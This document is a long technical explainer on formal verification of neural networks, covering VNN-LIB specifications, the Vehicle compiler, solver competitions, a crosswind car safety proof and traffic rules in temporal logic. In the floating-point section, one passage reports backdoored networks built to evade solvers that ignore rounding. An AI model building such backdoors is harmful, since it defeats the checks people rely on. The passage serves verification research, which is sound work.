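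An author who forgets to negate the property learns almost nothing from the solver's answer. If the last assertion is "clear of conflict is not the lowest", the solver can return `sat` because the network gives sensible advice in a single encounter, even if it gives bad advice in many others.

Some requirements can't be written as a query even after negation. Suppose the designers want the pilot to be able to end any alert by changing speed. Then for every position, heading and speed of the intruder, there must be some own speed at which the advice is "clear of conflict". The negation is "there is an encounter in which, for every own speed, the advice is something else". This still contains a "for every", and a query can express only "there is". A query with both the encounter and the own speed as inputs would search for one combination that produces an alert, but finding one wouldn't show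 that the alert persists at every own speed.

The designers could partly work around this by picking ten speeds and using ten copies of the network to search for an encounter in which all ten lead to other advice. If the answer is `unsat`, at least one of the ten speeds works in every encounter, so the original requirement holds. A `sat` answer is inconclusive, because a speed outside the ten might still work in the encounter found.

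### What Vehicle compiles and what it rejects

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how Vehicle's compiler turns specifications into VNN-LIB queries and handles the negation. The embedding gap is harder to handle. A specification in physical units has variables such as the distance d, while a query may contain only the network's own inputs and outputs. The compiler therefore solves the conversion X[0] = (d − 19,791.091) / 60,261 for d and replaces every occurrence of d with the result, 60,261 × X[0] + 19,791.091.

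One property can need several queries. Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score. It fails if any one of the other four scores is as low or lower, so it needs four queries, one for each score. Property 6 also has four alternatives, but for two separate ranges of the angle, so it needs eight queries. Property 8 fails when neither "weak left" nor "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Each of the two can fail to be lowest in four ways, so the property needs 16 queries. Properties 9 and 10 need four each, property 7 needs two, and properties 1 to 4 need one each. The compiler produces all 42 queries in about half a second. Vehicle then combines the solver's answers with "and", "or" and "not" to get a verdict on each property.

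The compiler rejects two kinds of formula. One kind puts "for every" inside "there is", or the reverse, as in the speed example. A specification may still contain both side by side, as in "every head-on encounter leads to a turn, and some distant encounter leads to none", because each half becomes its own search.

The other kind is a formula with a conversion the compiler can't invert. Vehicle has a solver for linear equations, so it can handle shifting and scaling but not much else. If someone described the intruder's position in feet east and feet north, the distance would be the square root of a sum of squares, and the angle would need an inverse tangent. A more powerful solver could invert these, but the result would contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB can't express because it has only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

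People get round such limits by moving part of the requirement into the network, as in a power-grid benchmark from the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the benchmark's requirements involve sines and cosines, so its proposers added layers that calculate how badly each grid constraint is violated. The query then only has to compare the result with a threshold. As with `monthsSinceLastLeave`, this works, but the extra layers are now part of the specification, so a mistake in them is a mistake in the requirement.

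### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was simple enough for every team to write its own reader, which helped it spread. It was also a poor foundation for proofs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four faults and set out a new version that addresses them:

| Fault in version 1.0 | Change in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| No formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants | A formal grammar, with shared software for reading it |
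| Only one network, with one input and one output | Several networks, several inputs and outputs, and access to hidden nodes |
| No numeric types, so a solver could treat the numbers as it liked | A declared type for every input and output |
| No formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a solver or compiler was correct | A mathematical definition of what each query means |

Support for several networks expands what people can express more than any other change. A query can use `equal-to` to declare a second copy of the same network and compare its outputs on two inputs, as fairness and robustness requirements often do. It can also use `isomorphic-to` to declare a network with the same structure but different weights, for instance to compare a network before and after retraining. Under version 1.0, people first merged the networks into one large file, so they verified a different file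 from the one they deployed, and the solver couldn't reuse what it had derived about one copy for the other.

Hidden nodes are the values a network computes between its inputs and its outputs. A query can use `declare-hidden` to refer to one by name and constrain it. This helps only when someone knows what the value represents, as with the output of an encoder that feeds a second part of the network.

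The meaning of a VNN-LIB query was difficult to define because the query, unlike an SMT-LIB file, does not contain the whole problem. It refers to a network in a separate file, normally in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the ONNX documentation covers the convolution operator, a basic part of most image networks, in a single vague sentence. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", so that only this theory has to change when ONNX does. The theory lists what any network format must supply: its numeric types, a way to name nodes, and the function that each network computes.

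The standard's whole definition is also written in Agda, a language in which a program checks every definition and proof. This rules out contradictions within the standard. It doesn't show that any particular solver follows the standard, but it gives people a precise statement of what they would have to prove.

Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. At VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions, and four benchmarks in the second track existed only in version 2.0. Two of those four use the ACAS Xu networks in new ways. One tests pairs of similar networks, and the other tests whether an output moves in a consistent direction as an input increases.

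### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, with unlimited precision. Computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every step, so a property proved for the real-number version can be false for the version that runs.

A requirement proved for a network over real numbers can fail when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. In a two-node example, the first node adds 16,777,216 (2²⁴) to its input and applies ReLU, and the second subtracts 16,777,216 and applies ReLU again. Over real numbers, the output equals the input whenever the input is positive, so a solver can prove that every input between 0.5 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. But the common 32-bit format cannot represent fractions or odd integers just above 16,777,216. When the first node adds any input between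 0.5 and 1, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, so the deployed network outputs 0 and violates the proven requirement.

Somebody might build a network like that on purpose, though not by accident. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Zombori and co-workers built networks with hidden backdoors that a solver can't detect if it ignores rounding. They also report that Jia and Rinard wrote an algorithm that searches for inputs on which a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic fails in floating point.

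Errors can also produce a false counterexample. Vehicle's tutorial checks property 3 on one of the networks and reports a counterexample with a heading of 3.09999732192. Property 3 only covers headings of at least 3.10, so strictly speaking this isn't a counterexample. The network value 0.49338 converts back to exactly this heading, but 3.10 corresponds to about 0.4933804, so some program in the chain seems to have rounded to six decimals. The network may well give the same bad advice at 3.10, but the reported numbers don't establish it.

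It would not be much of a discovery anyway, because Katz and colleagues had left the tutorial's network out of property 3. That network, 1_7, is for encounters where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues also left out the neighbouring networks for 80 and 100 seconds, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be sensible advice when the aircraft in all three cases have that much time left.

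VNN-LIB 2.0 has the author declare the number type of each input. If the type is `float32`, the solver has to respect 32-bit rounding. Declaring an input as `real`, as in the query above, lets the solver use real arithmetic, and the author accepts that the result might not hold in floating point. This compromise is sensible because banning real arithmetic would have excluded many existing solvers.

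Even specifying `float32` doesn't fully determine a network's outputs, because the result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the additions, and an ONNX file doesn't fix that order. The same file can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 dealt with this by running every reported counterexample on one fixed version of the software. The input had to meet the specification exactly. If the outputs missed it by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count as evidence against another tool that had answered `unsat`.

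### What checking costs

Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network satisfies linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list comes out true, where each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU nodes can calculate the value of a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

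```
1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))
```

Each clause of the 3-SAT formula has a node that outputs 1 if at least one of the clause's three parts is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A final node adds up these outputs, and the query requires the total to equal the number of clauses. Some extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Any fast method for checking networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems that people have tried to solve quickly for decades.

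The ReLU nodes make verification difficult. Each one is either active, passing its value on, or inactive, giving zero. If every node's state were fixed, the problem would reduce to linear inequalities, which are easy to solve, but 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, tries a state for a node only when it has to, and its reported results show at most 69 such choices in a row. It still took about four and a half days of computing to prove property 1 on 41 networks.

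Today's best solvers start by calculating upper and lower bounds for every node, layer by layer. Often the bounds alone prove the property. If they don't, the solver splits the problem into cases and tightens the bounds in each. VNN-COMP 2026 allowed about two minutes for each combination of ACAS Xu network and property. Its main track had 3,373 problems in all:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total | Wrong, or no valid counterexample |
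|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on years of work by several universities. Vibecheck came second. Its team of two developed it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, which wrote the solver. One of the organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, as a baseline, and it solved almost half of the problems.

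The 94% solve rate on this benchmark may not carry over to the problems people want to check. Almost a third of the benchmark's problems concern networks with only a single hidden layer of 128 nodes. For a harder benchmark, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about six image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be verifiable. With 1,000 seconds per problem, it left about 5% unsolved overall and 14% for one of the classifiers.

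The difficulty of verifying a network doesn't depend on size alone. One benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, though some of its problems change only one pixel. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify than other networks of the same size. The two in the competition's transformer benchmark have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the proposers replaced one standard component to make them easier to check. The difficulty that Katz and colleagues proved also applies to transformers that contain ReLU layers. The attention mechanism adds exponentials and products of calculated values, which their theorem doesn't cover. These results are far from a proof about a large language model.

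### "The image shows a pedestrian"

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because the inputs are physical measurements. For a car's camera, the natural requirement is "if the image shows a pedestrian, the network detects a pedestrian". VNN-LIB can state that the network detects a pedestrian, as a comparison of scores. Stating that the image shows a pedestrian would need a formula that determines this from thousands of brightness values. Such a formula could replace the network, but nobody has one.

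The usual substitute is local robustness. For a photo that a person has labelled "pedestrian", it requires the network to give the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. VNN-LIB can express this requirement. In the transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Shifting the photo sideways by a few pixels changes many brightness values by far more than that, so the proof doesn't cover the shifted photo, even though it still shows a pedestrian.

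Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, but for most tasks that set has no precise mathematical definition. Small regions around the training examples can be used instead, but they leave out nearly everything in between.

Text raises the same difficulty. A VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP includes a small network that decides whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings of a question. Most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, and a user's wording may fall outside it.

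Another approach uses a second network to define what an image shows. In a benchmark on driving images, a generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of the road with a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the query requires the estimate to be close to the original distance. "The image shows a vehicle 10 metres ahead" then means exactly that the generator produces the image when its distance input is 10 metres. A solver can work with this definition, but the proof covers only the generator's pictures. It would still hold if the generator never drew a vehicle at night, or drew one at 12 metres when the input was 10.

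## From one decision to a running system, with a car in a crosswind

Each ACAS Xu property concerns one call of a network, but a collision develops over many calls. Daggitt and colleagues use a simpler system to show how a proof can cover a whole run. A network steers a car along a straight road in a changing crosswind and must never let it leave the road. Boyer, Green and Moore verified a hand-written controller for a similar problem in 1990. Daggitt and colleagues call their version a toy scenario, and it is small enough that a reader can follow the whole proof.

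### How the car moves

The road is 6 metres wide, so the car is on it while its sideways position p is between −3 and 3. Time passes in steps. The car has a sideways velocity v, the wind pushes it sideways by w per step, and a sensor gives a reading s of the position. At each step the wind changes by some amount d, and the sensor is off by some error e:

```
new w = w + d                    d between −1 and 1
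new p = p + v + new w
new s = new p + e                e between −0.25 and 0.25
new v = v + network(new s, s)
```

Every value starts at 0. The network receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in velocity. It receives neither the wind speed nor the velocity, and both can grow without limit. For example, the model allows a car to steer into the wind at 50 metres per step while the wind pushes it back at the same speed.

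The equations can be combined into one. In each step the car moves sideways by some distance, and in the next step it moves by the same distance plus the network's output and the new wind shift. Therefore:

```
next position = 2 × current position − previous position + output + d
```

The first two terms give the position the car would reach if it kept moving as before. The network has to roughly cancel them to keep the car near the centre line.

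### Why a condition on single calls can't say "never"

Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* describes staying on the road as a temporal property of the whole system, including the car, the road and the physics. A VNN-LIB query about one call to the network has no variable for the car's position or the wind, and the car must never leave the road, however many calls are made.

Perhaps some cleverly chosen condition on single calls could still pick out exactly the safe controllers. Three controllers show that none can:

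- The cautious controller returns the previous reading minus twice the current one, which cancels the car's motion except for sensor errors. The car stays within 1.75 metres of the centre, so no reading is ever beyond 2. For readings beyond 2 this controller would return 100, but that never happens.
- The drifting controller returns the same value plus 1.2, whatever the readings. The car can get 2.95 metres from the centre, but no further.
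- The mixed controller copies the drifting one while both readings are within 2, and otherwise copies the cautious one. Two full gusts in the same direction can produce a reading of 2.2. The mixed controller then returns 100, and the car shoots off the road.

For any readings, the mixed controller gives the same output as one of the two safe controllers, so it meets any condition on single calls that both of them meet. At best, a condition on single calls can be sufficient for safety, but some safe controllers, such as the cautious one, will fail it.

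### The property of the network

Daggitt and colleagues use this condition, where x is the current reading and y the previous one:

```
if x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25,
then −1.25 < network(x, y) + 2 × x − y < 1.25
```

The network itself takes readings scaled from the range −4 to 4 down to the range 0 to 1. Vehicle accounts for this and produces two queries, one for each way the condition can fail. The first is:

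```
x0 ≥ 0.09375     x0 ≤ 0.90625
x1 ≥ 0.09375     x1 ≤ 0.90625
16 × x0 − 8 × x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75
```

The last line of the second query has "≥ 5.25" instead. That line involves both the inputs and the output, so tools that can only bound the output over a box of inputs can't handle it. Partly for this reason, Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Marabou proved both queries `unsat` in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. The network has more than 20,000 nodes, which they admit is far more than the task needs.

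An early draft of their paper gives the input range in an intermediate step as "3.25 ≤ p0 ≤ −3.25". No number satisfies this, so a query that contained it would be `unsat` for every network, even one that steered badly. The error didn't reach the final queries.

### The induction over time

The rest of the proof is written in Agda, a proof assistant also used to define VNN-LIB 2.0. Proof assistants can be used to prove properties over unlimited time, but they work poorly on large networks. Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest network anyone had verified entirely in a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

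Vehicle therefore exports the car's network to Agda as an unknown function, along with the statement that it has the property above. Whenever Agda checks the exported file, it calls Vehicle, which compares a fingerprint of the network file with the one it recorded during verification. If someone has retrained the network since then, the check fails.

It remains to show that any controller with the property keeps the car on the road. Let the forecast be p + v + w, the position the car will reach in the next step if the wind doesn't change. An invariant that works has three parts:

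- The position is between −3 and 3.
- The latest reading is within 0.25 of the position.
- The forecast is strictly between −2 and 2.

All three hold at the start, where every value is 0. Suppose they hold at some step. The next position is the forecast plus a wind shift of at most 1, so it is less than 3 metres from the centre and the car is still on the road. Both readings are then within 3.25, so the network's property applies.

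That leaves the new forecast, which equals 2 × new p − p + output. Rewriting the positions as readings minus their errors gives:

```
new forecast = (output + 2 × new s − s) − 2 × new error + old error
```

The property keeps the bracket strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The errors change it by at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the new forecast is again strictly between −2 and 2. Since the invariant holds at the start and every step preserves it, the car never leaves the road.

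The bound of 1.25 is half the road's width (3 metres) minus the most that a gust (1) and the sensor errors (0.75) can take up. The proof leaves no margin, so it would fail if the wind could shift by 1.1. The car might still be safe in that wind, because a particular network may steer more accurately than the property requires.

The work divides as follows:

| Part | Done by |
|---|---|
| Equations for the car, wind and sensor | a person |
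| Property of the network | a person |
| Translation into queries and into Agda | Vehicle |
| Proof that this network has the property | Marabou |
| Invariant, and the argument for one step | a person |
| Check of that argument | Agda |

The original problem, with the hand-written controller, also needs an invariant. Imandra, an industrial reasoning system, comes with a worked version that uses only whole numbers and assumes an error-free sensor. Its invariant lists 13 "good" combinations of position and total sideways speed (v + w), all with a forecast between −2 and 2.

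Imandra also proves that if the wind stays steady for at least four steps, the car returns to the centre line. The network's property is too weak to guarantee this. The drifting controller satisfies that property, but in a steady wind with a perfect sensor it keeps the car 1.2 metres off centre forever.

### Other provers and continuous motion

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) repeats the car proof in the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The proof holds for every controller with the required property, so a retrained network only needs to be checked for that property.

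All four versions rely on Vehicle's compiler and the solver being correct. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions assume the property without the fingerprint check, so they would not detect it if someone replaced the network.

Real cars move continuously, not in steps. The same paper also covers a continuous system, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin using five facts about the patient, such as weight and temperature. The drug's concentration depends on every earlier dose, and proofs about it need exponentials and derivatives. The safety proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq. Its authors believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for all time.

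KeYmaera X, a prover built for systems that mix continuous motion with computer control, supports a similar division. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a safety proof about the car to derive a test for the network's input-output pairs. The car is safe for all time if the network's output passes the test for every input inside the invariant.

### Joining copies of the network

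Unrolling avoids the need for an invariant. It joins k copies of the network by the equations of motion and asks a solver for a run that goes wrong. Here is the query for k = 2, with p1, p2 and p3 for the first three positions after the start:

```
d1, d2, d3 between −1 and 1
e1, e2 between −0.25 and 0.25

p1 = d1
s1 = p1 + e1
c1 = network(s1, 0)
p2 = 2 × p1 + c1 + d2

s2 = p2 + e2
c2 = network(s2, s1)
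p3 = 2 × p2 − p1 + c2 + d3

p2 < −3 or p2 > 3 or p3 < −3 or p3 > 3
```

The first position needs no check because one gust can't move the car more than a metre. VNN-LIB has no separate variables for wind shifts and sensor errors. But the equations contain only sums and fixed multiples, so someone could add the equations to the two copies of the network as extra layers, making one large network with five inputs (the shifts and errors) and two outputs (p2 and p3).

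If the answer is `unsat`, the car stays on the road for three steps, whatever the wind and sensor do within their limits. This result doesn't cover the fourth step, and checking more steps requires more copies of the car's network. Two copies have more than 40,000 nodes, and 100 copies would have more than two million.

A system can run safely for several steps before it fails. Suppose a patient's body clears 20% of a drug between doses, and the drug's level starts at 0 and must never exceed 50. A controller that always gives a dose of 12 produces levels of 12, 21.6, 29.3 and so on. The level is 49.9 after the eighth dose and 51.9 after the ninth, so unrolling only eight steps would miss the failure.

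### Finding an invariant

Now suppose a small network with two ReLU nodes chooses the dose:

```
dose = max(0, 20 − 0.5 × level) + max(0, 3 × level − 120)
new level = 0.8 × level + dose
```

Starting from 0, the level goes to 20, 26 and 27.8, and settles near 28.6. The requirement that the level stay between 0 and 50 is not an invariant, because at a level of 50 the network gives a dose of 30, and the new level is 70. The solver would report this as a counterexample, although no run that starts from 0 reaches 50.

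The narrower condition "the level is between 0 and 40" does work. In that range the second node gives 0, so the new level is 20 + 0.3 × level, which lies between 20 and 32. A single query about one step establishes this, and it follows that a level that starts between 0 and 40 stays in that range at every later step.

A barrier function expresses the same idea as a number. It assigns a value B to every state so that:

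- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every forbidden state.
- Every step from a state where B is at most 0 leads to another such state.

For the drug, B = level − 40 meets all three conditions. In a system with a dozen variables, a good B is much harder to guess, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. Training gives only a candidate, which a solver still has to check. The third condition takes the most computation to check, because its query contains the controller once and the barrier network twice, before and after the step. If the check fails, the controller may still be safe, and a different B might prove it.

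### What current tools can verify

Most automatic tools for neural controllers compute a region that contains every state the system could be in at each moment, rather than using induction or exact unrolling. They then test whether this region avoids the forbidden states. The region is usually larger than necessary, and the excess tends to grow with every step.

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares such tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. Every requirement has a time limit, from 0.4 to 40 seconds of simulated time. Most ask the system to stay inside a region, avoid one or reach one:

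| Benchmark | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a distance of at least 10 + 1.4 × speed for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | all four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach was inconclusive |
| Airplane | keep the sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 for 2 seconds | three tools found a violation |
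| Pole on a cart | be upright and centred from second 8 to second 10 | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | for 40 seconds, obey a speed limit that depends on the distance | nobody solved it |

The controllers, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, are much smaller than the crosswind car's network. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps in which excess can build up. The spacecraft's simulated runs looked stable, but the region CORA computed exploded in size. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the spacecraft's nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition.

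Unlike the ACAS Xu properties, one benchmark includes a requirement about the aircraft themselves. It uses nine networks from a related system that advises on climbing and descending. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the vertical distance between the two must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds.

The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to the advice. The analysis replaced this with a fixed rule for the pilot, such as always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Under both rules, the tools proved safety for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the system was safe under the middle rule and unsafe under the other. Any violation under a fixed rule also violates the original requirement, but the proofs don't cover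 a pilot who varies the choice from one second to the next.

A result can also depend on how a tool models the controller. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network acts every 0.05 seconds. Three tools modelled this timing and proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and it found a violation.

The controller's training also affects how long verification takes. In a navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states.

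The competition has no equivalent of VNN-LIB, and its organisers still describe the requirements in plain text. Their report lists one piece of advice as a descent of at least 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound, so the intended unit is surely feet per minute. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format that would also record how the controller and the physical system connect, but it would catch this error only if it included units.

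### When time has no limit

The crosswind question is decidable for a fixed number of steps, because the unrolled query is finite and contains only sums and ReLU nodes. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a physical system that only passes the network's output back as its next input.

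The proof turns a computer program into a network whose three inputs and three outputs are the program's current line and the values of two counters, before and after a step. Each line of the program adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0, and each call of the network carries out one line. Programs this simple can perform any calculation that a computer can, so by Turing's result about halting, no algorithm can always determine whether the loop reaches the "stop" line.

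*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves that checking LTL requirements is undecidable for agents whose networks have a memory of their own. It also points out an error in an earlier undecidability proof, which built a function with a sudden jump out of ReLU nodes. ReLU networks are continuous, so they cannot compute such a function. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction avoids the problem by working only with whole numbers, since a continuous function can change value between them.

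When the physical system follows simple enough equations, as the crosswind car does, one can still search for a violation by unrolling one step, then two, then three, and so on. The search eventually finds a violation if one exists, but it never ends if the system is safe, so it cannot prove safety.

Some safe systems of this kind have no invariant built from linear inequalities, so a failed search for one doesn't show that a system is unsafe. If every safe system had such an invariant, a program could list all conditions of this form and have a solver test each, while a second program unrolled more and more steps. One of the two would always succeed, so the problem would be decidable, which contradicts Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem.

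## Traffic rules and quantities that change over time

Many traffic laws, like the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, limit a measured quantity over a period of time. Researchers have written some of these laws in formal languages that can express both time limits and measurements.

### The cut-in rule

German drivers must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When another car cuts in, the driver behind it is suddenly too close without having done anything wrong, and needs time to drop back. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew on the German traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They give the driver three seconds from the start of the cut-in. With words in place of symbols, their formula is:

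```
always (
  if   inSameLane(ego, other) and inFrontOf(ego, other)
       and not once[0,3] (cutIn(other, ego)
                and previously not cutIn(other, ego))
  then keepsSafeDistance(ego, other) )
```

"Ego" is the automated car, and "other" is a vehicle ahead of it. The formula is written in a version of metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to the LTL operators, that can also refer to the past. `once[0,3]` means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and "cutting in now but not a moment ago" is true only when a cut-in begins. The formula therefore requires a safe distance except during the three seconds after a cut-in begins.

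The safe distance depends on the ego car's speed v and the other car's speed u, both in metres per second:

```
safe gap = v² / (2 × 10) − u² / (2 × 10.5) + 0.3 × v
```

The formula assumes that the ego car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the other car can brake at 10.5, and the ego car takes 0.3 seconds to react. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe gap is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres.

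An MTL formula contains only true-or-false statements, so a separate program has to calculate the safe gap and report whether the car keeps it. Signal temporal logic (STL) allows numeric comparisons in the formula itself. Lilo, the language described in Imiron's *SpecForge User Guide*, works in this style, with `past` for "once":

```
system SafeGap

signal gap: Float
signal speed: Float
signal otherSpeed: Float
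signal aheadInLane: Bool
signal cutInStarts: Bool

def safeGap: Float =
  speed * speed / 20.0
  - otherSpeed * otherSpeed / 21.0
  + 0.3 * speed

spec restoreGap =
  always ((aheadInLane && !(past [0, 3] cutInStarts))
          => gap > safeGap)
```

### STL and its robustness value

A signal has a value at each moment of a run. An STL formula is true or false at each moment, and it also has a robustness value, a number that measures how far the run is from the opposite verdict. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard definitions:

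| Formula | True at time t if … | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| gap > 11 | the gap at t is more than 11 | gap − 11 |
| not φ | φ is false at t | minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of the two values |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t+a to t+b | the smallest value of φ in that period |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | the largest value of φ in that period |
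| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time from t+a to t+b, and φ at every time from t until then | for each possible time, take the smallest of ψ's value then and φ's values before it; the answer is the largest result |

The value of "φ or ψ" is the larger of the values of φ and ψ, and "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". A formula is true if its value is positive and false if its value is negative.

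Suppose a car cuts in at second 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the safe gap stay at 11 metres throughout. Here are two possible drives, with one measurement per second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Drive A: gap | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Drive A: gap − 11 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Drive B: gap | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
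| Drive B: gap − 11 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

True-or-false signals have no margin, so they count as plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false. The rule's "if … then" has the value plus infinity whenever the rule doesn't apply, so only seconds 4 and 5 affect the minimum. Drive A passes with a robustness of min(4, 3) = 3, and drive B fails with min(−1, −2) = −2.

The simpler formula `eventually[0,3] (gap > 11)` also looks like a fair translation of "restore the gap within three seconds". Its value is the largest margin in the first four columns, which is 2 for drive A and 1 for drive B. Drive B now passes, because its driver restored the gap for a moment and then lost it again.

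An "until" formula can add a condition on the waiting period. For example, `(gap > 5) until[0,3] (gap > 11)` also requires the gap to stay above 5 metres until it exceeds 11 metres. In drive A the gap first exceeds 11 metres at second 3, and the value there is the smallest of 13 − 11, 6 − 5, 8 − 5 and 10 − 5, which is 1. The robustness is the largest value across the seconds, and the earlier seconds all give negative values, so it is 1.

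Robustness gives some protection against measurement error. Drive A's value of 3 means it would still pass if every gap were 2 metres shorter than measured. A search program can also try to improve the robustness value. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to create dangerous cut-ins for testing driving software. The program adjusts the cars' paths until the drive satisfies a formula that requires both a dangerous cut-in and a safe response.

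A plain STL formula doesn't specify which car has to make it true, so the program could satisfy the part about a safe response by moving the attacking car back, which cancels the attack. Zeng and colleagues label each part of the formula with the car it may move. They also divide each margin by a typical size for that quantity, because taking the smaller of two margins might otherwise mean comparing metres with metres per second. Someone has to choose those typical sizes, and the choice affects the robustness value but not whether the formula is true.

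### What the law leaves open

Maierhofer and colleagues point out that traffic laws are usually imprecise because courts have to judge cases with incomplete evidence. A formula needs exact thresholds, and they chose these:

| Idea in the rules | Threshold |
|---|---|
| time to restore the gap after a cut-in | 3 seconds |
| reaction time | 0.3 seconds |
| abrupt braking | slowing by more than 2 metres per second squared |
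| congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| only slightly faster than the next lane | less than 20 km/h faster |
| impeding traffic | at least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed |

The results can depend heavily on these numbers. A reaction time of one second would raise the safe gap at 108 km/h from 11.1 to 32.1 metres. With the original reaction time but weaker braking of 8 metres per second squared, the gap would be 22.4 metres.

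The rule against braking "unnecessarily" took more than a threshold. Under the formal definition, braking is unnecessary in two cases:

- No vehicle is ahead in the lane, and the car brakes abruptly.
- A vehicle is ahead at a safe distance, and the car slows more sharply than that vehicle by over 2 metres per second squared.

A driver who brakes hard for a tyre on an otherwise empty road therefore violates the rule, because the definition considers only vehicles. The printed formula also has a mistake. It says "if the car is slowing, then one of the two cases holds", which is true of any car that isn't slowing, so read literally it classes steady driving as unnecessary braking. The experiments must have used "and" instead of "if ... then", since most vehicles passed.

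Conditions can also combine in different ways. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should allow for conditions when they choose a following distance. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) has separate multipliers for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle, but applies only the largest. Fog on a wet road therefore requires no more room than the worse of the two alone. Multiplying the factors would be at least as natural.

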